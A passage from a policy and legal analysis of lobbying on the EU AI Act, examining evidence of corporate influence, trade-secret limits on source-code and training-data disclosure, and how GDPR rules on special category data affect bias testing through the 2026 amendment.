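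If a company opposes compulsory certification and the law then requires it, the submission and the law both mention certification, so their measured alignment rises. Even if lobbyists had softened every duty in the Act, the text would still contain much the same keywords. Lake's method therefore could not have detected capture, and the fact that it found none is not evidence that capture did not happen.

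The two official texts also have different purposes. The White Paper argues for a policy, including public support for research and business, while the Act sets out duties, so some of the shift from innovation to governance would have occurred without a consultation. The keywords may also exaggerate the shift. "Regulation" counts towards the governance theme, which grew by far the most, and the Act is called "this Regulation" throughout its own text. Unless Lake's cleaning removed that phrase, part of the growth is an artefact of the wording.

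Lake also claims that the pattern was already there in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but did not analyse the proposal, so there is no way to tell whether a theme faded in the proposal or in the negotiations afterwards.

Lake acknowledges much of this and treats alignment as correspondence, without claiming influence. A later tool could help readers identify companies' opinions. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the topics in 4,322 replies about a planned consumer law and to attach an exact quotation to each topic. About 99% of the quotations matched the source. Readers can use them to check whether a company was for or against something, but somebody still has to compare its position with the law.

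### Reconstructing what happened

Researchers can also try to establish who asked for a change, who listened, and who altered the draft. Dür calls this process-tracing. Much lobbying takes place in private, so the record nearly always has gaps, and researchers who mistake a gap for an absence of lobbying will underestimate influence. Interviews fill some gaps, but lobbyists and officials both have reasons to misrepresent their roles. In EU trade policy, for example, NGOs and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

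Researchers disagree about what counts as influential. Dür describes an oil industry forum that wanted to prevent a European compensation fund for oil spills and succeeded. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions.

A researcher can also go wrong by filling gaps in the evidence with an assumption. For the thesis *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, Padeiro (2024) interviewed policymakers in the Council about five large technology companies. Padeiro "assumes the existence and influence of lobbying" and sets out to demonstrate its impact. A study that starts from this assumption can describe how companies lobbied, but it cannot test whether the lobbying worked.

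Schyns's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* is the fullest reconstruction of lobbying on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, published it in February 2023. Schyns used documents that the Commission and Council had released on request, interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts, and records of 1,012 meetings about AI with MEPs. Schyns concludes that technology companies "have reduced safety obligations" and won exceptions for some of their key products.

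The documents are good evidence of what companies asked for. In July 2022 Google sent the Commission a paper arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the duties under discussion "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Minutes from July 2021 show that Microsoft discussed the draft's possible effect on start-ups with the head of the Commission department responsible for the draft. Council minutes from May 2022 show that governments disagreed over whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all. These records date from the time of the events, which makes them more reliable than later recollections.

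Schyns gives no record of an official changing a clause because a company argued for it, and concedes that secrecy makes it "difficult to ascertain specifically how this played out". Schyns then infers from the outcome that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". This is again a match between request and outcome, with better information about timing. The minutes also contain another explanation. The Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", a reason that follows from the design of its own draft. It later came to support including such systems, which is the opposite of what Google and Microsoft wanted.

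The meeting records measure lobbying activity, not its effect on the law. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer organisation BEUC with 18. Members of two centre and centre-right groups held 61% of the industry meetings. Companies may have persuaded these politicians, or may have met them because they already agreed. The records are also incomplete, because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings.

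A judgement about influence can go out of date within months if it rests on an unfinished text. Schyns published before the trilogue and thought strict duties for general-purpose AI "highly unlikely". The final Act has a chapter on these models, so the companies did not get the complete exclusion they had asked for. How demanding the chapter is remains debatable, and Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that the campaigners went on to investigate lobbying over the Code of Practice.

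### Public submissions and private lobbying

A public submission has a date and a sender, and once the Commission publishes it, opponents can read and answer it. Private lobbying covers a company's meetings and emails with officials, ministries or politicians, and the papers it gives them directly. A company could ask for one thing in public and another in private.

Some evidence suggests that companies' public positions are a fair guide to what they want. Dür and colleagues took 251 positions that Commission officials had attributed to groups in interviews and compared them with those groups' written consultation replies. Agreement was high, at 0.87 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The comparison used only three broad categories, so it would have detected a company that took opposite positions in public and in private, but probably not one that publicly asked for a clearer duty and privately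 for a weaker one.

The larger difficulty is that companies also lobbied Parliament and the Council, which their submissions to the Commission do not record. Schyns found that neither Council diplomats nor MEPs' assistants had to declare meetings with lobbyists. One assistant said lobbyists did better to meet assistants because they do the drafting. Facebook told the Commission in 2021 that it was in touch with national governments and MEPs about the Act.

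EU Regulation 1049/2001 lets the public request documents that EU institutions have written or received. But institutions can withhold whole classes of documents without giving a reason for each one, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. National governments can be just as secretive. The Good Lobby's *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation?* describes requests for records of ministries' meetings about AI with companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the documents released were blacked out except for a couple of words.

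Even consultation replies can be hard to obtain. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale made a formal request for the replies to the 2024 consultation on general-purpose models. A published submission may therefore be the only public record of an argument that the company also made in many meetings. It is good evidence of what the company wanted but gives little indication of how the argument reached the people who decided.

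### How to test a single demand

The record does allow one to follow a demand through the successive texts:

1. **The request.** Who made it, when and in what words? Did bodies with different interests want the same thing?
2. **The 2021 proposal.** If the draft already contained the point, comments on the draft cannot have put it there, though earlier submissions or meetings might have.
3. **The Council's text of December 2022 and Parliament's of June 2023.** The text in which a change first appears narrows down who made it. If that is the Council's, the place to look for a cause is the national governments, which the Commission's consultations did not address.
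4. **The 2024 Act.** The comparison has to be between duties, since a shared label like "deployer" can hide a disagreement about who does the work.
5. **The 2026 amendment.** A demand that failed in 2024 may have succeeded two years later, possibly for new reasons.
6. **Rival explanations.** Had the Commission already planned the change? Did the form of law require it? Did an outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, alter what legislators wanted?

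If the final text matches a company's request, that shows only that the company got what it asked for. The case for influence is stronger if the change came after the request, no independent body wanted it, and the wording is close, as with the data centres. A record of an official accepting the suggestion would be close to proof. Most demands about the AI Act were general and came from many companies at once, so one can usually conclude only that companies pushed for a change, legislators then made it, and the lobbying may have helped.

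## Did trade secrets limit what companies must disclose?

The AI Act still contains the clause that IBM wanted deleted in 2021, which lets authorities request a system's source code (the instructions its programmers wrote). But an authority now has to try other ways of checking the system first. Most other disputes over trade secrets ended in a similar compromise, in which legislators kept the duty to disclose but limited who would see the information or how detailed it would be.

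### What counts as a trade secret

Directive (EU) 2016/943, known as the Trade Secrets Directive, protects information that meets all of these conditions:

- It is secret, which means that people who normally deal with such matters do not generally know it and cannot easily obtain it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The person who controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

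A combination can be a trade secret even if every part of it is public. A restaurant's recipe, for example, may qualify although anyone can buy the ingredients. Similarly, developers train many AI models partly on public web pages, and a developer can argue that its choice of pages is a trade secret.

Trade secrecy suits AI companies better than other forms of intellectual property. *High-risk AI transparency* (Söderlund, 2025) explains that developers often struggle to show the inventive step required for a patent or the creativity required for copyright. Trade secret protection requires neither and has no time limit.

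But the directive allows EU and national laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities in the public interest. It also protects whistleblowers. A company claiming a trade secret must be able to say what the secret is. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, cite a survey of European court decisions in which judges routinely rejected vague claims, such as that "all company information" was a trade secret.

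### What companies expected to lose

In its 2025 paper *AI Act Simplification*, the German digital industry association Bitkom argued against showing source code to authorities because they "lack the technical means and resources to adequately safeguard the code". Bitkom said that if the code leaked, attackers could look for weaknesses in it, and someone could sell it or give it to competitors. It concluded that only providers should handle such information. It asked for the deletion of Article 74(13), on national authorities' access to source code, and Article 92(3), which gives the Commission a similar right.

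In a position paper quoted in Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), the trade association CCIA wrote that the trade secrets of model developers "need to be safeguarded at all costs". It called the exact content used to train a model "very sensitive information" in a fast-moving market.

Both arguments depend on information reaching a competitor, and the chance of that varies with who receives it. Competitors will read anything a company publishes, while a regulator would pass information to them only by mistake or through wrongdoing. The risk with business customers is somewhere in between, since some compete with their supplier or may later buy from one of its competitors.

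Bitkom drew much the same distinction when it discussed the EU's partly public register of AI systems. Providers must register a system there even if they conclude that it is exempt from the high-risk rules. Bitkom wanted them to keep a record of that conclusion instead and show it to authorities on request. So it accepted that authorities could see a provider's documents, at least when the alternative was a public register.

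Söderlund accepts that competitors could copy an algorithm if they knew enough about it, and that people could manipulate a system if they understood how it worked. But companies have also used secrecy to hide discriminatory or careless practices. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is protecting a valuable method or hiding an embarrassing fault until someone is allowed to inspect what it keeps secret.

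### What regulators may see

National market surveillance authorities check products that are already on sale, including high-risk AI systems. They can ask a provider for its technical documentation, which records how the provider developed and tested the system and why it made the main design choices. The 2021 proposal required this documentation, and the Act still does, with no exception for trade secrets.

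Legislators changed the rules on training data and source code. The French government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated the new wording on 6 May 2022 in a Council draft, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil*. The European Commission's *Article 74* page shows that the Act kept this wording almost unchanged.

| What the authority wants | 2021 proposal, Article 64 | The Act, Article 74 |
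|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and testing data | "full access" | "full access", but "limited to what is necessary to fulfil their tasks" |
| Remote access to that data | By "appropriate technical means" | "where appropriate and subject to security safeguards" |
| Source code | If "necessary to assess the conformity" of the system, on a reasoned request | The same, and only if tests and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient" |

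The Act's rule on source code sets two conditions, necessity and the failure of other checks. The proposal already required necessity, so only the second condition is new.

If an authority suspects that credit-scoring software marks down applicants from certain districts, it has to read the documentation and test the software before it can see the code. It could, for example, submit invented applicants who differ only in their address. Such a test may well settle the question, and may even work better than reading the code, because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on numerical settings derived from data, not written by programmers. But if the programmers did write a rule about districts, the authority could find it at once by reading the code, and the new condition delays that.

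It is unclear who was behind the change. The French government wrote that it wanted to clarify how much access authorities should have to information, "in particular" source code, but did not say who had asked for this. IBM had made its request several months earlier, and companies may have persuaded some national governments. The governments may equally have applied the general principle of EU law that an authority should use the least intrusive measure that works. Either way, IBM got much less than it had asked for.

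Companies got a more favourable rule on notified bodies, the accredited organisations that inspect certain products before sale. The 2021 proposal would have let these bodies, too, request source code. Söderlund reports that the Act instead gives them access to a system's "relevant parameters". Notified bodies often outsource their work, and Söderlund suspects that legislators were responding to providers' worries that this would threaten confidentiality, but cites no record of that reason.

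This was an odd choice if legislators wanted to protect the most valuable secrets. The parameters are the settings that training produces. A competitor who obtained them, and knew how the model was built, could come close to reproducing it without paying for the training.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities, can see the documentation of systems listed in Annex III. If they can't tell from the documentation whether somebody broke the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to arrange tests. The 2021 proposal gave them the same powers.

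Article 78 requires everyone who receives information that companies disclose under the Act to keep it confidential, and it mentions source code by name. In the 2021 proposal, this duty applied to national authorities and notified bodies. The final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, adds the Commission and "any other natural or legal person involved" in applying the Act.

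Trade secrets legally do little to limit what market surveillance authorities can see, but these authorities may still see little because they must first decide to investigate. A provider that assesses its own system can keep the documentation on file until an authority asks for it.

### What business customers learn

Providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may endanger health, safety or rights, and the human oversight it needs. A bank that buys credit-scoring software would therefore learn how often the software erred in tests, but it would not receive the source code or a copy of the training data.

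Legislators expanded the list between 2021 and 2024, adding information that helps deployers interpret and explain a system's output, the computing resources it needs, and guidance on its logs. They also weakened one item by requiring providers to report how well a system performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", a condition the 2021 proposal did not attach here. The condition makes sense for systems such as software that balances an electricity grid, which has no such groups. But this may be the most useful item on the list for a bank that wants to know whether its software works worse for women, and the provider makes the first judgement about what is appropriate.

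In principle, companies have a better case for withholding information from customers than from regulators. Article 78's confidentiality rules are aimed at authorities and others who apply the Act, so a provider has to rely mostly on contracts to stop customers from sharing what it tells them. If it has hundreds of customers, one of them may well share it anyway.

However, Article 13 mainly requires companies to disclose results and warnings. Knowing that a system is right 92% of the time does not enable a competitor to build it. Microsoft had told the Commission in 2020 that developers should be open about the limits and risks of their systems, which is most of what the article requires.

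A similar rule applies to general-purpose models. Firms that build on a model are entitled to the documentation they need to integrate it and comply with the Act. Margoni and King read this entitlement as covering only what is strictly necessary, because the same article protects trade secrets.

### The public summary of training data

Companies had more reason to worry about publication. The 2021 proposal did not require any developer to publish information about training data. Parliament added this duty for copyrighted material in June 2023, and the final Act extends it to all training content. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. A developer cannot avoid this by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points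 out.

Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary of training content is meant to help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" enforce their rights. But under the same recital, the Commission should also take account of trade secrets and aim for broad coverage over technical detail.

By then, developers had become more secretive. Open Future notes that OpenAI published the composition of the training data for its GPT-3 model, but not for the later GPT-4.

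In the 2024 consultation, people therefore argued about the meaning of "sufficiently detailed". CCIA's warning about "the exact content used to train" a model was part of this debate. Open Future, a European think tank that works on access to digital resources, replied that CCIA was objecting to something the Act did not require. Developers must describe their training content but do not have to disclose the content itself.

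Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had proposed their own form for the summary. They wanted developers to name their datasets, list the sources, and explain how they obtained and processed the data. Copyright holders would need this to find out whether a developer had used their works. Publishers would want to know which websites the developer had copied and whether it had respected their objections. Users of a company's email or social media service would want to know whether it had trained a model on their messages.

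Open Future proposed examining each kind of information separately, first checking whether it meets the legal definition of a trade secret. Data from public websites and public collections is not secret, and neither is a free software tool for cleaning it. A company's internal data may well be secret, but a short description of it reveals much less. If the information is a trade secret, the Commission would still consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the interest in secrecy, since the Trade Secrets Directive allows a law to require disclosure on that ground.

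This is a good answer to CCIA's "at all costs", which has no basis in the directive, but it is less convincing on the value of the information. Open Future also argued that summaries would help start-ups find and license good training data. If so, a developer's list of sources is valuable to its competitors, which supports the developer's claim that secrecy gives the list commercial value. Open Future concedes that some of the information, but not all of it, may be valuable to competitors.

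Developers could also have made a stronger argument than CCIA did. Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web, is not secret, but the way a developer filters it and mixes it with other sources may be. Margoni and King agree that the instructions for selecting data could be a trade secret, but they doubt that anyone could work them out from a list of datasets, because many ways of filtering could lead to a similar list. They also accept that some specialised collections could qualify, such as medical images that experts have labelled and the company has kept confidential.

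That seems right for a list of names but not for a table of exact proportions, which would let a competitor copy the mixture without knowing how the developer arrived at it.

The Commission's template, published on 24 July 2025, has separate parts for public datasets, licensed data, material scraped from websites, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Developers must name the main public datasets but may describe private ones in general terms. For scraped websites, they must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

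Developers also have to explain how they respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and how they removed illegal content. They do not have to list individual works or reveal their instructions for selecting data.

A large newspaper can probably find its website in such a summary, but it will not learn which articles the developer used. A photographer's small website is probably not listed, because it is likely to be among the 90% of domains that the developer may leave out.

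Margoni and King call the template a major advance, but think it still favours secrecy as a precaution and leaves too many choices to developers. They want developers to publish more identifying details about datasets and to give the AI Office a confidential annex on anything they want to withhold, so that the Office could check whether withholding it was justified.

The template is closer to what CCIA wanted than Open Future's form would have been, although developers still have to publish a summary that no law required before. The Commission had to take trade secrets into account under Recital 107, regardless of the 2024 replies. But the replies may have influenced how cautious it was, for instance in choosing 10% of domains rather than a higher figure.

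### Is a secret still secret once a regulator knows it?

Trade secrets did legally limit what companies must disclose. Information stops being a trade secret when people in the field generally know it or can easily get it. It remains one if a company shares it only with an official who must keep it confidential. Söderlund calls this arrangement qualified transparency, a term from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale. An expert body sees everything, keeps it confidential and acts on the public's behalf. If a whistleblower published the same information, it would no longer be a trade secret.

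A provider cannot withhold information from a regulator by calling it a trade secret. As Söderlund observes, the regulator's access under the Act does not depend on whether the information is a trade secret. The provider must hand over what the regulator needs to check compliance, and the regulator must then keep it confidential.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under privacy law in February 2025, in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result. EU privacy law gives people a right to such information, but the company withheld part of it as a trade secret.

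According to Margoni and King, the Court held that the company must at least give the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot require that trade secrets always come first. The customer must also be able to understand the explanation, however complicated the system is.

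Margoni and King think the same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, so that an authority, not the developer, decides whether a trade secret justifies leaving something out of a training-data summary. They cite an earlier ruling on public contracts, *Antea Polska* (C-54/21), in which the Court held that public bodies must check a bidder's claim that part of its bid is secret rather than simply accept it. Even if the claim is justified, they must still disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

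Extending the credit ruling to the AI Act would be reasonable, but the Court has not done so. That ruling rested on a person's right to information about a decision made with their own data, whereas the AI Act gives copyright holders a public summary and no individual right to demand more. The ruling therefore strongly supports confidential disclosure to authorities but gives weaker support for publishing more, because even in the credit case the Court let an authority decide what the customer would see.

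Leaving the first decision to developers can also let a weak trade secret claim keep information hidden for years. Disputes usually reach court after the company has withheld the information, and the other side often has less money and knows less about the facts. Margoni and King want the AI Office to give a reasoned decision on each claim and to keep a public register of these decisions, with names removed, to discourage companies from claiming too much. They admit that the authorities could themselves cause delays if they are short of staff.

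### Leaks and over-broad requests

The industry's best reply to the legal argument that confidential disclosure preserves secrecy is that confidentiality can fail in practice. A duty of confidentiality does not stop hackers, and if an authority lets source code leak, no court can make it secret again.

Bitkom's doubts about the authorities' resources have some support. Söderlund points out that governments have underfunded many of the national authorities that enforce privacy law. More than 60% of EU companies with vacancies for the relevant experts have trouble filling them, and public bodies will probably find it no easier. But an authority short of experts is also unlikely to request much source code. In its argument about source code, Bitkom gives no example of an authority leaking any.

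An authority can also reduce the risk by inspecting the code on the provider's own computers, so that no copy leaves the building. Margoni and King suggest secure computing environments for sensitive data, and note that courts in trade secret cases already let a few named people see confidential material under strict conditions. Bitkom asked for the authority's power to be removed, rather than for safeguards like these.

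Deleting the power to read source code would have had a limited effect. Bitkom's definition of source code excluded documentation, training data and a model's learned weights, so authorities would have kept their access to the datasets. Under general product law, they could still have demanded technical information and inspected a company's premises without notice. They would have lost the option of reading the code as a last resort, which they are most likely to need when they cannot trust the provider's own documents.

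Bitkom also argued that the power to inspect source code may conflict with the EU's trade agreement with Japan, which restricts each side from forcing the other's companies to disclose their code. Even if that is correct, it would justify an exception for Japanese software, but hardly prevent a German authority from inspecting a German company's code.

An authority investigating one suspected fault might demand everything the company has, including material about products that nobody has complained about. The Act addresses such over-broad requests more directly than it addresses leaks. It limits authorities' access to data to what their task requires, and they must give reasons when they request source code. Article 78(2) adds that authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it against cyberattacks and must delete it when they no longer need it. But the authority makes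 the first judgement about what is necessary, and a provider that disagrees may have to hand over the material before a court hears its objection.

The Digital Omnibus kept the power to request source code in Article 74(13) and did not change the 2024 conditions for using it, so Bitkom did not get the change it wanted.

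## Did privacy law stand in the way of checking for bias?

The AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data, such as data on ethnicity, to look for bias, but only where this was "strictly necessary". In the same 2025 paper in which it objected to source code access, Bitkom asked the EU to delete "strictly". The Commission did so in the amendment it proposed that November, but Parliament and the Council put the word back.

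Companies were right that privacy law can get in the way of checking for bias, but they drew different conclusions from this. The Commission's first draft of the Act had offered a way around the conflict.

### What an employer cannot calculate

Take an invented employer that uses software to screen job applications. To test the software, its recruiters read a large batch of applications themselves and find 1,000 qualified applicants. The software rejected 120 of them, so it wrongly rejects 12% of qualified people. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 belong to the ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. The same total could come from two very different programs:

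| | Majority (800 people) | Minority (200 people) | Everyone (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed software | 96 rejected (12%) | 24 rejected (12%) | 120 rejected (12%) |
| Biased software | 64 rejected (8%) | 56 rejected (28%) | 120 rejected (12%) |

An employer without ethnicity data sees only the last column, which is identical in both rows. If *a* is the error rate for the majority and *b* the rate for the minority, all it knows is that

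$$0.8a + 0.2b = 0.12$$

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the minority's error rate could be anything from 0%, if all 120 rejected applicants belong to the majority, to 60%, if they all belong to the minority. The employer may not know that the minority makes up a fifth of its qualified applicants, and then it cannot work out even this range.

Hiding ethnicity from the software doesn't prevent bias, because the software can still mark people down for having a foreign degree or living in a certain postcode, which may be more common in the minority. An employer that suspects this and changes the software still needs data on ethnicity to find out whether the change helped.

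### What the GDPR forbids

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the processing of special category data. These are data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. EU law also forbids employers to discriminate on several of these grounds, so Article 9 often bars an employer from using the data it would need to test for bias.

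The prohibition covers less than companies sometimes implied. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so it does not prevent an employer from comparing error rates for men and women or for older and younger applicants. The employer still needs a lawful reason to use this data, as it does for any personal data.

Article 9 also has an exception for explicit consent, but consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, and a job applicant may worry that refusing will count against them. Another exception allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if an EU or national law provides for it, with suitable safeguards. The United Kingdom used this exception while it was still a member state. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity. So the GDPR let legislatures permit bias tests,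 but an employer in a country without such a law had little to rely on except consent.

### An argument against a duty, or for a permission

If the law requires a test for bias but forbids using the data needed for it, legislators can drop the requirement or allow the data to be used. Companies used this conflict to argue for both changes.

In 2020, Google warned the Commission about privacy law and training data as another reason not to write new rules. IBM wanted companies to check for bias, so it evidently didn't think privacy law ruled out all such checks.

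Bitkom cited the conflict between privacy law and bias checks to ask for wider permission to use personal data. It wrote that providers need this data throughout a system's life to notice bias, and that the Act contained "unnecessary limitations that may reduce the effectiveness of bias mitigation". This argument doesn't require a weaker duty to check for bias, so a civil rights organisation that wanted more testing could also make it.

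It is unclear which use was more common, because none of the counts of submissions described earlier separates them. The argument against a duty presumably faded after April 2021, because the Commission's draft then included both a duty to look for bias and permission to use the data needed to do so.

Companies that opposed a duty to check for bias also made arguments unrelated to privacy. KI Bundesverband's *The EU AI Act* (2023) is a position paper from a German association of more than 400 AI firms. It quotes the language model developer Aleph Alpha, which objected that several duties proposed by Parliament, including the "assessment of bias in data sources", were "not feasible without a clear understanding of the intended use". The objection holds for error rates. For example, nobody can count wrongly rejected job applicants before an employer has decided what the job is. But a developer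 can check much earlier whether its data sources barely mention some groups or mostly insult them.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

Article 10 of the 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases. Article 10(5) let them process special category data where "strictly necessary" for monitoring, detecting and correcting bias. The Commission presented this as a matter of substantial public interest, which would make the AI Act itself the law that the GDPR's exception requires.

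The draft Act already allowed companies to process sensitive data to check for bias, so that permission cannot have come from comments on the draft. Google's warning and others like it may have alerted the Commission to the conflict with Article 9 of the GDPR in 2020, but anyone drafting a duty to look for bias would probably have noticed it anyway.

The permission then became narrower. The 2021 draft asked for appropriate safeguards and gave a few examples, such as limits on re-use and pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes. In June 2023, Parliament proposed a list of conditions that a provider would have to meet in full. The 2024 Act has six, which European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) carried over into the amended law:

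- The provider cannot detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
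- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Legislators also removed the word "monitoring", so the 2024 permission covered only "bias detection and correction". They made the duty more demanding too. The draft had required only an examination for bias, whereas the Act requires providers to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. Legislators did narrow the duty to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Between 2021 and 2024, companies therefore ended up with a heavier duty and a permission with more conditions, which neither version of their argument was meant to achieve.

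The 2024 permission also had a practical gap because it applied only to providers. In the hiring example, the provider is a software firm that may never have dealt with the applicants. The employer could ask applicants about their ethnicity, but it is a deployer and so could not use the permission. If the employer had obtained the ethnicity data in some other lawful way and given them to the software firm, the firm could have tested the system but could not have passed the data to anyone else, such as an outside auditor.

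### Did "strictly necessary" survive in 2026?

Bitkom wanted Article 10(5) to say "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", arguing that the stricter term went beyond the GDPR and might discourage providers from testing at all. It also wanted providers to be allowed to keep the data after a first correction, because bias can appear later, when the system is in use.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed extending the permission and moving it to a new Article 4a. European Parliament and Council negotiators compared the successive versions in a table dated 8 May 2026. In the Commission's version, providers of high-risk systems could use the data to the extent "necessary". Deployers of these systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, could use it where "necessary and proportionate".

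The EU's data protection authorities objected to the weaker test in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the National Law Review, they recommended that companies still be allowed to use the data only where strictly necessary, within a clearly limited scope and with robust safeguards. They did not reject the extension outright, and Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that they supported the aim of making the Act easier to implement, as long as this did not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

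Parliament put "strictly" back for providers of high-risk systems but left "necessary" alone for everyone else. The Council put "strictly" back for both groups and in the rule on what companies must record. The final text follows the Council on all three points, so "strictly necessary" now applies to more companies than before.

| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Commission's 2025 amendment | Adopted 2026 text |
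|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Providers of high-risk systems | The same | Also deployers of these systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models | As in the 2025 amendment |
| Test | "strictly necessary" | "strictly necessary" | "necessary", with "proportionate" added for the new groups | "strictly necessary" |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards, with examples | Six conditions | The same six | The same six |

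For the new groups, the adopted text also requires that the bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It includes a sentence from Parliament's version under which the extension creates no duty to test, so a company whose chatbot is not high-risk may now use special category data to look for bias, but Article 4a does not require it to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias when the rules for such systems start to apply.

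The extension took effect before the high-risk rules, which the same amendment postponed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The European Parliament and Council wanted Article 4a to apply without the same delay so that providers could lawfully look for bias while preparing for the high-risk rules. Otherwise, they might have had to wait until December 2027 for permission to do this.

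Bitkom got neither of the two changes it requested. Companies may still use the data only when strictly necessary, and they must still delete it after correcting the bias. The extension to deployers and to other systems was the most valuable change for companies, but Bitkom had not asked for it in its passage on Article 10(5).

Bitkom's paper may have influenced the Commission, which made exactly the change of wording Bitkom requested. But "necessary" is also the word in the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, and the Commission could have taken it from there if it wanted to simplify the Act. The data protection authorities' influence on Parliament is also uncertain. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on Mondaq, describes Parliament's stricter conditions as in line with the authorities' opinion. Parliament may have followed their advice, or preferred the wording it had approved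 in 2024.

The word "strictly" probably mattered less than either side suggested. The EU's Court of Justice has long held that exceptions to data protection may apply only where strictly necessary, so a court might well have applied that standard even without the word. The law on data processing by police already requires strict necessity for special category data, and Article 4a has to comply with that law too. Still, a company lawyer who reads "strictly" will probably advise more caution, and Bitkom's worry that some firms will decide not to test is plausible, at least for firms with no duty to test.

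Bitkom had a better argument about deletion. Suppose the software firm in the example corrects the bias and releases a new version a year later. The easiest way to check the new version is to run it on the same 1,000 applicants and compare the results, but the firm can't do this once it has deleted the data on their ethnicity. The argument is weaker for monitoring a system in use, because the employer needs to know the ethnicity of the new applicants rather than last year's.

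Deletion can also be harder than it looks, because a model may retain traces of the special category data used to retrain and correct it. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found it unclear how companies should deal with requests to correct or erase personal data embedded in a complex model.

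### Can a company test without sensitive data?

The main objection to a wide permission is that a list of applicants' ethnicity, made to prevent discrimination, can also make discrimination easier. The Dutch childcare benefits case shows the risk of an organisation having data on people's origins. The tax authority used nationality as a risk factor when it selected benefit claims for checks, and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International, which investigated the case, called in 2021 for a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores of this kind.

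The Dutch case explains why legislators insisted on limits to re-use and access. It does not show that bias tests are harmful, because the authority was scoring people, not testing software for bias, and nationality is not special category data. Supporters of testing can reply that an employer that knows nothing about ethnicity may discriminate just as much, without anyone being able to prove it. Both concerns are reasonable, and under Article 4a companies have to consider whether they can test for bias without special category data, because they may use it only if other data would not be effective.

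An employer can test hiring software without using any real person's data by inventing pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and checking whether the software treats them differently. This works well if the software reacts to names, but it will miss the biased program in the example if that program marks down foreign degrees, because both applications in a pair list the same degree.

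A proxy is information that stands in for the missing data, such as a surname or a postcode. Suppose a program that guesses ethnicity from surnames recognises 150 of the 200 minority applicants and wrongly adds 40 people from the majority. If its mistakes are unrelated to who was rejected, the employer will measure an error rate of about 24% among the applicants it labels as minority and 9% among everyone else. The real rates are 28% and 8%, so the employer will measure a gap of about 15 percentage points instead of 20.

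The proxy can also overstate the gap. If the software reacts to surnames, it will treat minority applicants with typical minority surnames worst, and those are the applicants the proxy identifies.

Using proxies may not avoid the legal problem. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in *OT* (C-184/20), that data from which someone's sexual orientation can be inferred fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. The case concerned published declarations of interests that named people's partners. By the same reasoning, an employer that guesses applicants' ethnicity from their surnames is very probably processing special category data, even though the guesses are inaccurate.

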